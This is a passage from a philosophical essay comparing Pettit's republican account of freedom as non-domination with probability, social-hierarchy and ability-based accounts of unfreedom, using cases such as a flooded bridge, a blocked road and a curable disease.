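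Even so, the argument supports only the first of the two claims. On this argument, the farmer has a complaint against the landowner that she could not have against the river. Someone can accept this and still think that she lost some freedom in both cases, and that she also suffered an insult from the landowner.

### Does only domination make people unfree?

To close this gap, Pettit needs a substantive reason to deny that the flood made the farmer unfree, because the meaning of the word "unfree" doesn't rule it out. He distinguishes two tests for a theory of freedom. The analytical test is whether it respects enough of what people take for granted about freedom to count as a theory of freedom. The substantive test is whether it makes freedom important and demanding. He grants that even Hobbes's theory, which counts floods as obstacles to freedom, more or less passes the analytical test,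 so anyone who says that the flood made the farmer unfree is not misusing English.

He finds one in the principle that only another agent's control makes a choice properly unfree, for which he cites Lawless. In *Gruesome Freedom*, Lawless (2018) argues that theories of freedom as non-interference mix two concerns that are better kept apart: people want a wide range of options, and they want other people's respect. A theory that counts only the constraints other people impose fits neither concern. Someone who cares about her options has no reason to ignore the flood, which closed the bridge as surely as the lock did. Someone who cares about respect has no reason to object to every interference, because much interference is not disrespectful. Lawless would keep the distinction between personal and impersonal obstacles, but base it on what he calls "the social conditions of respect".

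This improves on Berlin's bare stipulation. If the lock is a problem because of what it does to the farmer's standing with the landowner, there is a reason to treat it differently from a flood that leaves her with identical options. This view also suggests why the argument about floods tends to make little progress. One side takes "freedom" to be about options, and the other takes it to be about how people stand towards one another.

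But Lawless supports Pettit less than the citation suggests. In the 2017 paper, Lawless says he has no objection to calling the concern for the range and quality of people's options "freedom", as long as nobody confuses it with the concern about agency. Someone who followed this advice could say that the flood reduced the farmer's freedom in one sense and the landowner reduced it in another.

Lawless also doubts that another's control is always a threat. In chess, each player can capture the other's pieces at will, and if one player lost this power, neither would have a game to play. Pettit could answer that the players agreed to the game and can resign. Lawless replies that the power to enter or leave a relationship always depends on other relationships that nobody chose. A couple can marry by saying "I do" only because an institution already gives the words that effect. He concludes that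 slaves and wives under patriarchy are unfree because someone else has the standing to make decisions that ought to be theirs. On this account, the landowner's key makes the farmer unfree only if crossing the river ought to be her decision. Judging that requires a theory of who ought to make which decisions, and Lawless admits that he has not supplied one. Pettit designed his theory to avoid such moral judgments at the level of single choices.

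Pettit has a more practical reason for distinguishing interference from obstacles that nobody intends. In *On the People's Terms*, as quoted by Lawless, he says that counting them together would lose the distinction between protecting people against "chance and incapacity and scarcity" and protecting them against one another. That distinction is worth keeping, since flood barriers and courts serve different purposes, but a state can keep it by recognising two kinds of unfreedom. Pettit also cannot say that only protecting people against one another is a public matter, because he mentions with approval the idea that victims of a natural catastrophe in one place should have a claim on the whole community.

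Pettit also argues against the view that constraint by impersonal forces is objectionable in itself. If it were, he says, people ought to regulate unchosen changes in their language, as the Académie française tries to do. The example is a bit weak, because hardly anyone loses an option when a word changes its meaning, whereas the farmer has lost a bridge.

George Rainbolt's recent *Freedom as Non-Constraint* takes the position that these arguments leave open. According to Christopher Woodard's (2025) review, Rainbolt counts domination as one kind of unfreedom, and being unable to do something, or finding it difficult, as another. Rainbolt can agree that flattery does not free the farmer and that the landowner may insult her in a way a river cannot. Brixel, in a University of Chicago dissertation, objects more strongly to theories that define freedom as the absence of coercion by other people,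 arguing that they cannot make sense of unfreedom that has no human source and cannot properly explain coercion either. On Brixel's own view, which comes from Aristotle and Marx, a person does something freely only if she does it for its own sake. A farmer who wades to market only because she would otherwise go hungry therefore does not go freely, regardless of who owns the bridge.

A republican could adopt something like Rainbolt's view and keep most of what matters to Pettit, including the claim that domination is the worse kind of unfreedom and needs its own remedies. The difficulty would be in the account of law. If the flood makes the farmer unfree because it leaves her with fewer options, it is hard to see why a fair speed limit does not make the motorist unfree, and Bentham would then be right that law itself reduces freedom.

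## Whether risk or social rank explains the complaint better

Suppose the landowner never locks the bridge but keeps the key. Pettit says the farmer can complain about the landowner's power over her. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson think she should worry about the risk that he will use it. Niko Kolodny thinks she should worry about her rank, since living by the landowner's permission makes her his inferior. Who is right affects what we should say about floods, because a river can put the farmer at serious risk but can't be her superior.

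### The chance of finding the bridge closed

In *Freedom from Fear* (2007), Goodin and Jackson argue that what matters about other people's power to interfere is how probable it is that they will. For a choice between two options, A and B, the probability of interference is the sum that Pettit also uses to describe Hobbes's view:

P(A) × P(Int if A) + P(B) × P(Int if B)

Suppose the farmer takes the bridge on 80% of market days and the ford on the other 20%. The landowner locks the bridge one day in ten, on days she can't predict, and nobody interferes at the ford. The sum is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, so he stops her on about eight market days in a hundred.

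Pettit objects, as he does to Hobbes, that she could reduce the sum to zero by always choosing the ford. A defender of the probability view can reply, as Berlin did, that each option counts whatever she prefers, so the 0.1 chance of interference at the bridge remains. Flattering the landowner would still lower that figure, but someone who cares about risk can accept this.

The probability view has more difficulty with slavery. Goldwater notes that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who also explain the slave's unfreedom by the likelihood of interference, concede that whether others interfere with a slave is then a contingent fact. Most masters do interfere, so the view classifies nearly every actual slave as unfree. But on this view, if a master were certain never to interfere, his slave would lose no freedom by belonging to him. Pettit thinks a theory of freedom should classify the slave as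 unfree regardless of the master's temper.

"Int" stands for interference by another agent, so Goodin and Jackson could leave floods out of the sum, but it is hard to see why they should if risk is what matters. A river that covers the bridge one day in ten strands the farmer on eight days in a hundred, the same as the landowner does. If it covers the bridge one day in five, it strands her on sixteen, which makes it twice as bad for her as the landowner. A farmer planning her year would want these numbers and would have little use for a rule that left out floods. On this view, masters and floods belong on one scale unless someone adds a stipulation like Berlin's to keep them apart.

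Pettit's theory also takes probability into account. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) say that a society should make non-domination as probable as it can, but they reject treating the landowner's good nature as a form of protection. They therefore disagree with Goodin and Jackson about whether the farmer still has a complaint when only the landowner's good nature keeps the chance of a locked bridge close to zero.

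### Inferiority to another person

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that she may still have a complaint, but that republicans have misdescribed it. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that every natural person has a claim against being placed below another in a social hierarchy. As Pettit summarises the view, someone can be another person's inferior in three ways. The other person may have power over her, have more power than she does over third parties, or receive more regard than she does for no good reason.

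Kolodny lists "tempering factors" that make such an inequality less bad or not bad at all, for instance because it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, gives the example of flight attendants, who can tell passengers what to do, but only on the plane. These factors do much less to temper the position of a landowner who controls the only dry road to market for forty years.

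Replying to his critics in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) argues that republicans have conflated two separable concerns. He calls domination an "unstable amalgam" of a concern with being insulated from invasion and a concern with social hierarchy. Two of his examples describe wrongs that Pettit's definition of domination misses. In the first, a society has no taxis, and drivers often give lifts to white hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, never to Black ones. Refusing someone a lift does not seem to interfere with her choice, but the practice still puts Black people in a lower position. In the second, the law punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Nobody has gained any power to interfere, yet the law expresses a difference in rank.

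In other cases there is power but no inferiority in Kolodny's sense. Only natural persons can be superior or inferior to one another, and he thinks it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. If a company owned the bridge, the farmer could not be inferior to the company itself, and the same would presumably be true of an artificial intelligence. Kolodny has a partial answer for collective bodies, which he gives when discussing the state. He says the state is "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and citizens can object to being the inferiors of those people. He thinks officials can avoid making citizens their inferiors if, among other things, they use their power only for impersonal reasons and citizens have equal opportunity to influence its use. The farmer could similarly object to being the inferior of the company's directors.

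Pettit's main criticism is that Kolodny makes subordination depend on the parties' attitudes. On Kolodny's account, the greater power of one party, Hyman, subordinates the other, Loman, only if Hyman exercises or endorses it, or if Loman submits to it, for example by feeling afraid or grateful. So either of them could apparently end the subordination without changing who has the power. Pettit's example is the marriage of Nora and Torvald in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald were entirely well disposed towards Nora and regretted the power that the law gave him, she would no longer be subordinated on this account. The account would also make it desirable, and perhaps obligatory, for the weaker party to cultivate indifference or defiance, and she would have herself to blame if she did not.

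This looks uncomfortably like the adaptation argument. The farmer gets rid of her complaint by changing how she feels about the landowner, who still holds the key. Kolodny can reply that the farmer would still have a separate worry about invasion, which is one reason for distinguishing the two concerns. But that worry seems mostly about risk. If the landowner is reliably kind and the farmer has no regard for him, Kolodny has little objection left to the arrangement, while Pettit's objection is as strong as before.

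Slavery does not help decide whether risk or social rank explains the complaint better, because a slave suffers from risk, power and low rank all at once. Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". A better test is a case in which two people have equal power over each other. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, describes the tempting thought that such power could not be arbitrary, since each person could deter the other by threatening to retaliate. That may be true of two farmers who hold the keys to each other's bridges, but it is less plausible if each could burn down the other's barn at night without being identified. Neither farmer would rank above the other, but each would depend on the other's forbearance, and this seems a bad way to live even if neither ever burns the other's barn.

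In the 2025 replies, Kolodny compares being exposed to a will with being inferior to a person, but he does not weigh either against exposure to a natural hazard. His wider scheme suggests what he might say. He remarks that a solitary hermit has no master and is free from invasion, and both would still be true if a river carried off the hermit's hut. But Kolodny also recognises freedom in the sense of having the resources for a fulfilling life, and the hermit would presumably have lost some of that. So Kolodny seems able to say that a flood reduces one kind of freedom and a master takes away another, which is close to the pluralism that Pettit wants to avoid.

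Pettit quotes Kolodny's suggestion that our strong dislike of having a superior comes from "the natural-historical legacy of pecking order in other social animals", as transformed by symbols and self-consciousness. This may well be true, and it would explain why landowners bother people in a way that rivers don't. But people presumably inherited a fear of deep water too, and explaining where a feeling came from does not show that the feeling is right.

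### Does any crowd dominate everyone?

Kolodny also raises a more general objection to republicanism, which *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) develops at length. Pettit says that a power to interfere dominates even if its holder will never use it. But any small group acting together could overpower almost anyone. If that power is enough for domination, it seems that everyone who lives near other people is unfree, and no law could change that.

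Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could do so alone. In one version, a hostile master is looking for a partner and the other two refuse. The slave is at the mercy of each of the kind masters, since he will suffer interference if either changes her mind. In another version, all three masters are kind. Two of them would now have to change their minds to put the slave in danger, but he still has reason to stay in their favor, and Pettit holds that nobody becomes free by doing that.

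A more realistic case concerns a Dalit, a member of one of the castes that others in India used to treat as untouchable. He is a strong young man with a knife, drawing water from a village well that upper-caste families also use, and he could fight off any single attacker. If an angry Brahmin looks for help to attack him, his safety depends on the bystanders refusing. Now suppose that all the villagers reject caste, and he draws his water without thinking of danger. Only their convictions have changed. Simpson argues that Pettit can't allow the villagers' convictions to free the Dalit, since Pettit doesn't allow a master's convictions to free a slave.

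Simpson thinks that people can have powers together that none of them has alone. Holidaymakers on a beach may be able to rescue a swimmer by forming a chain, although none of them could do it alone, and they have this ability before anyone has linked arms. Simpson thinks that a test taken from Kolodny overlooks such powers. To apply the test, we imagine that one agent wills to invade someone, hold everyone else's will fixed, and see whether the invasion happens. None of the three kind masters has the power to invade by this test, which would support the natural answer that domination needs a single will.

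Pettit needs powers of this kind himself, because he relies on the people to resist a government that escapes their control, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson turns this into a dilemma:

1. If people who have not yet organised can have a power together, then the citizens have the power to invade any one of their number, and so they dominate her.
2. If they cannot, then the people have no power to check the state, and the state dominates everyone.
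3. Either way, nobody has republican freedom.

This objection strengthens both rival explanations, risk and social rank. The draft paper *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* describes a return to probability as the apparent remedy, on the grounds that a violent attack is so unlikely under the rule of law that it should be left out of the calculation. Simpson is sympathetic to the idea that subordination is what is wrong with the relation between master and slave. He also concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue, since no institution can guarantee that a person's neighbours will not combine against them.

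### Possible for someone, or merely possible

Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two people who live nearby would each like to attack her, and could do it together but not alone. Neither knows what the other wants, and they have no plan. Lovett and Pettit deny that this pair dominates her, because the two could act as a team only if they shared an awareness of what they both wanted and of some way to do it, such as a place and time to meet.

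A group dominates someone if its members are already able to act together against that person should they wish to. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a "capable" team. They imagine a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the white customers know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will back up the order. The white customers therefore dominate him even if none of them tells him to leave.

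Pettit generalizes this point in his 2026 paper. It is *possible for* the landowner to lock the bridge, because he exists, has the key and can use it if he likes. It is *possible that* a stranger will some day buy the opposite bank and put up a gate. The stranger does not dominate the farmer today, and she should worry about him only in proportion to how likely he is to appear. She has reason to worry about the landowner both because he might lock the bridge and because he has power over her now. Pettit thinks the second concern remains however unlikely the landowner is to lock it.

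In this scheme, the river may rise, but no agent has the option of flooding the bridge, so the farmer has only the probability to worry about. This distinguishes a landowner from a river more clearly than the idea of permission did. But it is not yet an argument, because Goodin and Jackson could grant that the two kinds of possibility differ and still deny that a power nobody will use is worth worrying about.

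The reply works against the claim that every crowd dominates everyone. Strangers in a street are not a team just because together they could hurt somebody, and Kolodny's question about what would happen if everyone else turned against you concerns a possibility, not an agent. Pettit can also avoid Simpson's dilemma. Citizens may know that they would support one another against a government that abused its power without being ready to support one another in attacking a neighbour, so their power over the state does not automatically give them power over each other.

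The reply is less convincing for small groups. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave with three kind masters may have good reason to fear them and defer to them, because any two could so easily agree to act. They attribute this to the probability that the masters will *acquire* a power over him, and hold that they do not yet dominate him as a team. On this account, he may spend his days flattering people who do not dominate him, and a brief agreement between two of them is enough to make him dominated. Goodin and Jackson may reasonably ask why probability can explain this much fear and deference but not the rest.

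The reformed village is also a difficult case. Lovett and Pettit ask whether members of a group who came to share a wish to interfere would know that they shared it and how to act on it. In a village where everyone meets at the well, they probably would. The villagers then count as a capable team despite their change of heart, and the Dalit needs some protection besides their goodwill. A republican can accept this and point to the police and the courts, but an unpopular minority may doubt that a public able to control the police would use that control on their behalf. So domination is probably more common than the example of the jogger suggests, though it is not everywhere.

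### Powers that nobody knows about

The reply also relies on Pettit's requirement that a dominator know of its power, which excused the mill owner who had never heard of the ford. It also excuses people who would be willing to attack someone together but who each think they are alone in wanting to. Pettit reports Kolodny's two answers, that ignorance is hardly an *external* constraint of the sort republicans demand and that people are likely to discover the power sooner or later. Pettit considers the first irrelevant and accepts the second, but says that it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it has arisen.

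Pettit seems right about what the word "power" means, but the requirement has a strange consequence. Suppose ten villagers would each gladly join in lynching a Dalit, but each believes that the others would be horrified. Their willingness does not subject him to domination until someone overhears a remark and the ten discover one another. Until then, he is like a man living under an unstable hillside, in great danger but in nobody's power. Republicans would have to treat the villagers' hidden hatred as a kind of natural hazard. This is consistent, but few people in the Dalit's place would find the classification helpful.

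Dorothea Gädeke (2019) offers republicans a different way to narrow what counts as domination. She argues that domination has a structural dimension, which distinguishes it from opportunistic power, such as a mugger's power over someone he finds alone in a park. On her account, as Icardi explains it, a mugger dominates his victim only if his power over her reflects a lasting inequality between them, as it might if he were a man and she a woman in a sexist society. Icardi argues that this escapes the ubiquity objection, since a chance ability to hurt someone no longer counts as domination. Kolodny replies that Gädeke escapes the objection by giving up domination and describing social hierarchy instead. He has a point, because she now considers people's standing in society before considering who can interfere with whom. Pettit still holds that a mugger can dominate.

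None of these replies addresses Gerald Gaus's 2003 case of a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s "for old times' sake". The general knows what he has and can launch the missiles whenever he likes, but he almost certainly never will. Gaus finds it absurd to say that his own freedom increased when the general finally gave them up. Pettit cannot dismiss the general as a merely possible agent, because he already exists, unlike a crowd that might form.

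The case distinguishes the three explanations more clearly than slavery does. The risk is tiny, and the general has no dealings with Gaus that could make Gaus his inferior, so there is a serious complaint only on the republican theory. Some republicans, including Frank Lovett, would avoid this result by saying that domination requires a social relationship. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects that restriction and accepts that the general makes people unfree. On this view, the institutions are at fault for leaving one man in unsupervised control of such weapons.

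Most people who learned about the general's missiles would probably want someone to take them away, even if a psychiatrist certified that the general was harmless. They might well be satisfied if an engineer certified that a dam upstream was equally unlikely to fail. This difference is some evidence for Pettit's claim that power matters apart from the probability of harm. It is not conclusive, because people may trust engineers' predictions about dams more than psychiatrists' predictions about generals, in which case risk would explain the difference.

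## The objection that natural limits also make people unfree

Some philosophers think that natural obstacles such as floods and rockfalls also make people unfree. The example of the general and his missiles may show that power matters even when nobody will use it, but it doesn't refute this view. The simplest version of the view, the neutral test, counts any external obstacle as unfreedom, whatever its source. Hobbes held a version limited to obstacles that block what a person wants to do. Most recent writers who hold the view go beyond the neutral test by also counting limits inside the body, such as weak lungs.

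### One road, blocked in two ways

Suppose Ada and Bess farm in neighbouring valleys, and each has one good road to market. A rockfall blocks Ada's road. A quarry owner dumps the same amount of rock on Bess's road because he wants less traffic past his house. Both roads stay shut for ten days, though both women can still reach the market by a hill track that takes three hours longer. Ada and Bess therefore have the same options while the roads are shut.

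A defender of the neutral test says that they have therefore lost the same amount of freedom. The defender can accept that Bess has an extra complaint, because the quarry owner has broken the law, owes her compensation, and may well do it again next month. But we can say all of that with words like "illegal", "owes" and "danger", and saying that Bess is unfree and Ada is not seems to add nothing.

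Brookes (2025), in *On Freedom and Constraints*, makes a similar comparison using three cases in which a woman can't enter a building. In the first, somebody jumps in front of her to stop her. In the second, somebody locks the door and goes home without knowing that she wants to come in. In the third, the wind slams the door so hard that it breaks and won't open. Almost every theorist who defines freedom as the absence of interference calls her unfree in the first case and merely unable to enter in the third.

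The political philosopher G. A. Cohen once held that only other people can take away a person's freedom, but he later gave up this view. In an example of his that Brookes quotes, a man can't find his car key. On Cohen's earlier view, the man would have to find out whether someone had stolen the key before he could say that he was no longer free to drive, and nobody talks like that. Cohen is right about this, which is a problem for writers such as J. P. Day, who held that a tree across a path affects a walker's freedom if somebody put it there but not if it fell. It is less of a problem for Pettit, who agrees that the man is no longer free to drive and denies only that he is *unfree*. Everyday speech doesn't help much with that claim, because hardly anyone uses the word "unfree" in conversation.

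Gerald MacCallum (1967) argued that every claim about freedom involves a person, an obstacle, and something that the obstacle does or does not stop her from doing or becoming. All sides can agree that the person is Ada and that the action is getting to market, so the dispute is over which obstacles count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) defines negative liberty as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints, which leaves open where they come from. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, observes that theorists who count only obstacles made by other people often do so because they take freedom in the political sense to be a social concept. Ian Carter and Hillel Steiner, two such theorists, say that if we are interested in unfreedom as a relation between persons, then only other people's behaviour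 can produce it.

That is true, but it doesn't show that people lose freedom only through their relations with other persons. An inquiry into murders leaves out deaths by lightning without showing that nobody dies that way. Matthew Kramer draws the line in the same place as Carter and Steiner, but he rejects two popular grounds for it, namely whether people can remove an obstacle and whether they resent it. His own reason, on Brookes's account, is that questions about a person's overall freedom belong to social and political philosophy, and not to physics or engineering. But natural obstacles raise political questions too, such as who will pay engineers to clear a mountain road.

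### What people may do and what they can do

Van Parijs, in *Real Freedom for All* (1995), counts anything that shrinks a person's opportunities as a limit on their real freedom. As Brookes reports the view, a woman lacks the real freedom to swim across a lake if its owner would stop her, and she also lacks it if her lungs or legs are too weak. It makes no difference whether other people caused the weakness or whether anyone could cure it. Lack of money also limits real freedom, so someone who can't afford a cruise is not really free to join it.

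Van Parijs considers the objection that institutions distribute permissions ("mays") and not abilities ("cans"). A law that permits Ada to swim in the lake can't give her stronger lungs, so perhaps a theory of free institutions should deal only with permissions. He replies that what people can do depends systematically on what they may do. Whether Ada is strong enough to swim, or even survives the winter, depends partly on what food and shelter the law entitles her to.

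This argument works well for hunger but less well for the rockfall, since no law brought down the cliff. But laws determine whether Ada may call out a road crew and who has to pay for it, which affects how long the rocks stay there. So even a purely natural obstacle soon becomes partly a matter of permissions. The argument doesn't extend to obstacles that nobody could do anything about. Van Parijs counts those as limits on freedom anyway, because he aims for the freest possible society, not perfect freedom. Nobody expects a society to remove the limits that physical laws impose, so he sees no harm in including them.

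The economist Amartya Sen arrives at a similar view from his work on poverty and development. He uses "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as travelling or being well nourished, and "capabilities" for her real opportunities to achieve them. Ada lacks the capability to get to market by road, whatever is blocking her. Sen says little about the sources of obstacles. Brookes restates his view in the terms of this debate and concludes that a person who lacks a capability is unfree.

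One of Sen's examples shows where he disagrees with the republicans. A man lies unconscious after an accident. Two treatments would work equally well, and one would hurt less, but his friend knows he would have chosen the other. Sen says that if she asks the doctor for the treatment he would have chosen, she does it for the sake of his freedom, although he has no control over what happens. Sen calls this kind of freedom effective power, as opposed to procedural control, and thinks theories concerned only with control are too narrow.

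A republican can agree that the friend did the right thing. Still, the man gets what he would have chosen only because she knew what it was and was willing to ask for it. This may be the best anyone can do in an emergency, but as a permanent arrangement it would be much like the landowner's open bridge. Effective power explains what is bad about the rockfall but not about having a kind master.

### Schmidt's position between the two

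Andreas Schmidt agrees with Van Parijs about freedom but is closer to Pettit about unfreedom. In his Oxford thesis, *Freedom and its Distribution* (2013), he argues that a person is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it. Ability here includes strength, skill, money and the absence of obstacles. Kramer (2010) calls the same condition the "F Postulate". Schmidt returned to the subject of his thesis in the article *Abilities and the Sources of Unfreedom* (2016).

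Schmidt uses his examples against the view that freedom requires only the absence of interference. Harry and Henry are twins who are alike in most respects, except that Harry is blind. Nobody interferes with either of them, yet Henry seems to have more freedom. If only interference mattered, a man alone on an island with fifty square metres to walk about in would be perfectly free, which is also hard to believe. And if freedom doesn't require ability, everyone is free to jump from the Moon to Jupiter, since nobody would stop them, and to do infinitely many other things that no one can do. Pettit can accept all of this, because he makes capacity a condition of freedom.

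They disagree about when a person who is not free is also unfree. Schmidt thinks that this depends on the distribution of abilities across a population, and on whether somebody could have improved it. On his account, an obstacle makes a person unfree only if:

1. someone imposed it, or could have removed it and did not;
2. that person had evidence of how this would affect people's abilities; and
3. the result is a worse distribution of abilities than another one available at the time, which counts morally against what that person did.

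One distribution is better than another if people have more abilities under it and, other things being equal, if they share them more equally. Schmidt prefers an arrangement that gives two people 1,000 and 1,005 freedoms to one that gives them five each, so equality doesn't always come first. He also says nobody has to make an unreasonable sacrifice to improve the distribution.

In one of Schmidt's examples, a boy is exploring a cave beside a busy street when a small rock rolls across the entrance. The passers-by can hear him and know they could release him by stepping on a button in the ground, but nobody does, and he is trapped for weeks. Although no human act put the rock there, Schmidt thinks the passers-by make the boy unfree. If a boulder traps a caver, and the only person who comes past is a driver who could move it with her vehicle but doesn't know anyone is inside, the caver is merely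 unable to leave. A man who wants to live in a castle made of gold is also merely unable to do so, because building it would take too many freedoms from other people.

The account might apply to Ada's road as follows. Suppose the rocks deprive each of a hundred people of ten options, and clearing them would take one option from each of five hundred taxpayers. Clearing the road would then restore 1,000 options and remove 500. If the council knows this and leaves the rocks there, Ada is probably unfree to use the road. Now suppose the cliff is so unstable that reopening the road would require a tunnel, which would take five options from each taxpayer. That would remove 2,500 options to restore 1,000, so Ada is merely unable to use the road.

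This captures Ada's complaint against the council fairly well, but it makes her unfreedom depend on the price of tunnels. It also makes the caver unfree from the moment the driver hears a shout and decides to drive on, though nothing has changed inside the cave. Schmidt would probably accept both results, because he thinks that calling someone unfree suggests that something is morally wrong. He accepts that an imprisoned terrorist who would otherwise abduct many people may not be unfree. He says most other prisoners are unfree even when their sentences are just.

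So Schmidt does not support the neutral test. He agrees with Pettit that a flood nobody could have prevented or relieved makes no one unfree. But to count someone as unfree, Pettit requires an agent with control, while Schmidt requires only a person who could reasonably have helped and didn't.

George Rainbolt is closer to Van Parijs, because he counts both domination and inability as unfreedom. According to the publisher's summary of his *Freedom as Non-Constraint* (2024), interference also makes people unfree even when they control it. This removes another republican distinction, the one between controlled and uncontrolled interference. A farmer who gives the landowner her key and orders him to keep her off the bridge on race days would be unfree to cross it on those days, even though she can call him off.

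Woodard observes that people turn out to be unfree in more ways than they might have thought. For example, they are unfree to leap over tall buildings. Rainbolt adds that some unfreedoms matter more than others. He is also looking for a conception of freedom worth honouring and promoting, even if it does not fit common usage, so a mismatch with common usage is no objection to him. Critics would do better to ask whether so broad a conception would be much use to anyone trying to promote freedom. A government can't do anything about people's inability to leap over tall buildings, but it can require lifts in them, which may matter a good deal to a person in a wheelchair.

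### A cure that nobody provides

Curable disease is a better test of these positions than rockfalls, because its cause is natural but someone may be able to end its effect. In a passage from *Positive Liberty* (1980) that Brookes quotes, Lawrence Crocker compares a law that makes an innocent person wear a blindfold with a society that leaves a blind person uncured when a moderate expenditure would restore his sight. Crocker assumes that nobody would defend the law, and thinks leaving the blindness uncured is "equally a blot against social liberty".

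Schmidt's blind twin, Harry, is a convenient patient. The table applies each philosopher's definitions to him.

| Harry's situation | Van Parijs | Schmidt | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cure exists | Unfree | Merely unable | Non-free |
| A cheap cure exists, but a legislature under fair popular control has chosen not to fund it | Unfree | Unfree | Non-free, probably with a claim to the cure |
| The only surgeon treats whom he likes | Unfree until he can see | Unfree if the surgeon refuses for no good reason | Dominated by the surgeon, whether or not he refuses |
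| A ruler makes Harry wear a blindfold after the cure | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |

For Pettit, then, the invention of a cure does not by itself turn blindness into unfreedom. It does so if it leaves someone able to decide at will whether Harry stays blind. The surgeon seems to have that power, if refusing to help can ever count as interference, and Harry therefore has a reason to please him. Schmidt's account covers the surgeon's refusals but not his power over patients he has yet to see. A legal entitlement to the operation would address both.

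The boy in the cave is a much harder case for Pettit. No single passer-by controls whether the boy gets out, since the next one could step on the button, and the passers-by are not acting as a team. It seems to follow that nobody dominates him and that he is non-free, like a caver on a deserted mountain. Schmidt's verdict is surely more natural here.

The legislature's case is harder to decide. Pettit can say that the legislature wronged Harry, because a society has to make sure that ill health doesn't shut people out of the basic liberties, but that it didn't subject him to anyone's will, because he shares control over its decision. Brookes thinks it insulting to describe a case like Harry's as "mere" inability, and has no doubt that disabled people would be equally upset about their condition whether or not they thought other people had imposed it. He offers no evidence for this second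 claim, and how upset people are is a poor guide to whether they are dominated. His better point is that Harry is now complaining about other people's failure to treat his disease, rather than about the disease itself. A theory that defines freedom by people's relations to one another can't easily dismiss that complaint.

Crocker raises a puzzle in the other direction. A captor traps a man on an island. The man later has children there, and some of the native islanders also want to leave, but the same water keeps them all in. The puzzle is whether only the man is unfree, while the others are merely unable to leave. A republican would say that the answer depends on who controls the crossing now. If the captor still patrols it, all of them are unfree, including the islanders he never meant to trap. If he has sailed away and died, nobody dominates any of them, though the man he trapped would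 find that conclusion odd.

Disability can involve both natural limits and limits that people impose, so calling someone disabled does not tell us whether anyone has made them unfree. *Disability as Inability* defends the view that disabilities are particular kinds of inability, and allows that an inability which society imposes need not be a disability. For example, a law against women driving would make a woman unable to drive legally without disabling her. A man who uses a wheelchair and can't get into the town hall is limited both by his legs and by a flight of steps that somebody decided to build.

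Enhancement could move the boundary again. Lee (2024), in *Unfreedom or Mere Inability?*, argues that biomedical enhancement may turn some people's mere inabilities into matters of unfreedom. Suppose a drug allowed people to work for three days without sleep. Lee's four routes might then look like this:

- People feel growing social pressure to take the drug.
- Employers discriminate against those who don't take it.
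- The drug brings new inabilities, for those who take it and for those who refuse.
- People come to see the need for sleep as a defect, which reinforces existing prejudice about human abilities.

Needing sleep would be no more of a biological limit than it is today, but it would make people vulnerable to others in a new way. A theory that already counts every inability as an unfreedom has some trouble describing this change. Van Parijs could say that people who need sleep lose real freedom because they can no longer get some jobs. That is true, but it leaves out the discrimination, and it would be equally true if a fall in trade had closed the same jobs.

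### Leaping over tall buildings

Since Pettit makes capacity a condition of freedom, he can say that his account already covers Ada's loss. She is not free to use the road, and her society probably owes her some help. But he does not call her unfree, and the example of tall buildings suggests why. If every inability makes people unfree, then everyone is unfree in countless ways that nobody minds. Kramer worries that counting every inability as unfreedom would make freedom impossible to measure, and Schmidt worries that it would make a prisoner unfree to fly around Venus.

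The worry about measurement is easy to overstate. Let N be the number of things that anyone could want to do, and suppose that Ada can do 40 of them and Bess 30. If every inability counts, Ada is unfree in N − 40 respects and Bess in N − 30. The difference is 10 however large N is, so adding impossible feats to the list doesn't change it. Adding them does change the percentages. If N is a million, both women are more than 99.99 per cent unfree, and a government that cleared every road in the district would hardly change that figure. If N is infinite, subtraction no longer works, but we can still compare the things Ada and Bess can do.

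Crocker and Van Parijs would list the impossible feats and then ignore them. Brookes prefers this approach because he finds it clearer to include everything at the start and argue afterwards about what matters. But Rainbolt, who says that some unfreedoms matter more than others, still has to explain why a blocked road matters more than a tall building, and he will presumably mention what people need and what others could do about it. Republicans ask such questions before they call anyone unfree, rather than afterwards as Rainbolt does, and it isn't obvious that either order is better.

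Republicans can also appeal to remedies. Steiner remarked that restraints imposed by nature are more relevant to the doctor and the physicist than to the political philosopher. This is partly right, but the remedy doesn't depend on where an obstacle came from. Ada and Bess both need someone with a digger. Bess also needs a court to stop the quarry owner from blocking her road again, though if he died the day after he blocked it, the digger would be enough. If Ada's rocks fell on land that only a spiteful neighbour has the right to clear, she needs a court too, even though nobody put the rocks there. The need for a court depends on whether someone now has power over the road, which supports Pettit's emphasis on control more than Day's distinction between trees that fall and trees that people put there.

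It doesn't follow that only control makes people unfree, because one theory of freedom can recognize two kinds of loss with different remedies. Garnett offers a model, although he writes about threats, not rockfalls. A woman who hands her wallet to a mugger is free to hand it over, since nothing stops her, but she doesn't do so freely. He concludes that being unprevented and being uncoerced are distinct goods, and that a theory of negative freedom needs both. Rocks can prevent Ada from using the road, but they can't coerce her. A critic of Pettit could say that the rocks make her unfree only in the first respect, and still treat a mugger's coercion as a separate loss that calls for the police.

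### What a society would owe Ada

Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "unfree". Pettit, Van Parijs and Rainbolt can all agree that Ada can't use the road, that Bess has a complaint against the quarry owner that Ada does not have, and that somebody should clear both roads. Kristján Kristjánsson, who also defends the distinction between inability and unfreedom, says that giving it up would be like calling both cars and bicycles "cars". But Rainbolt could still distinguish the two women's situations by saying that Ada is unfree through inability and Bess through interference.

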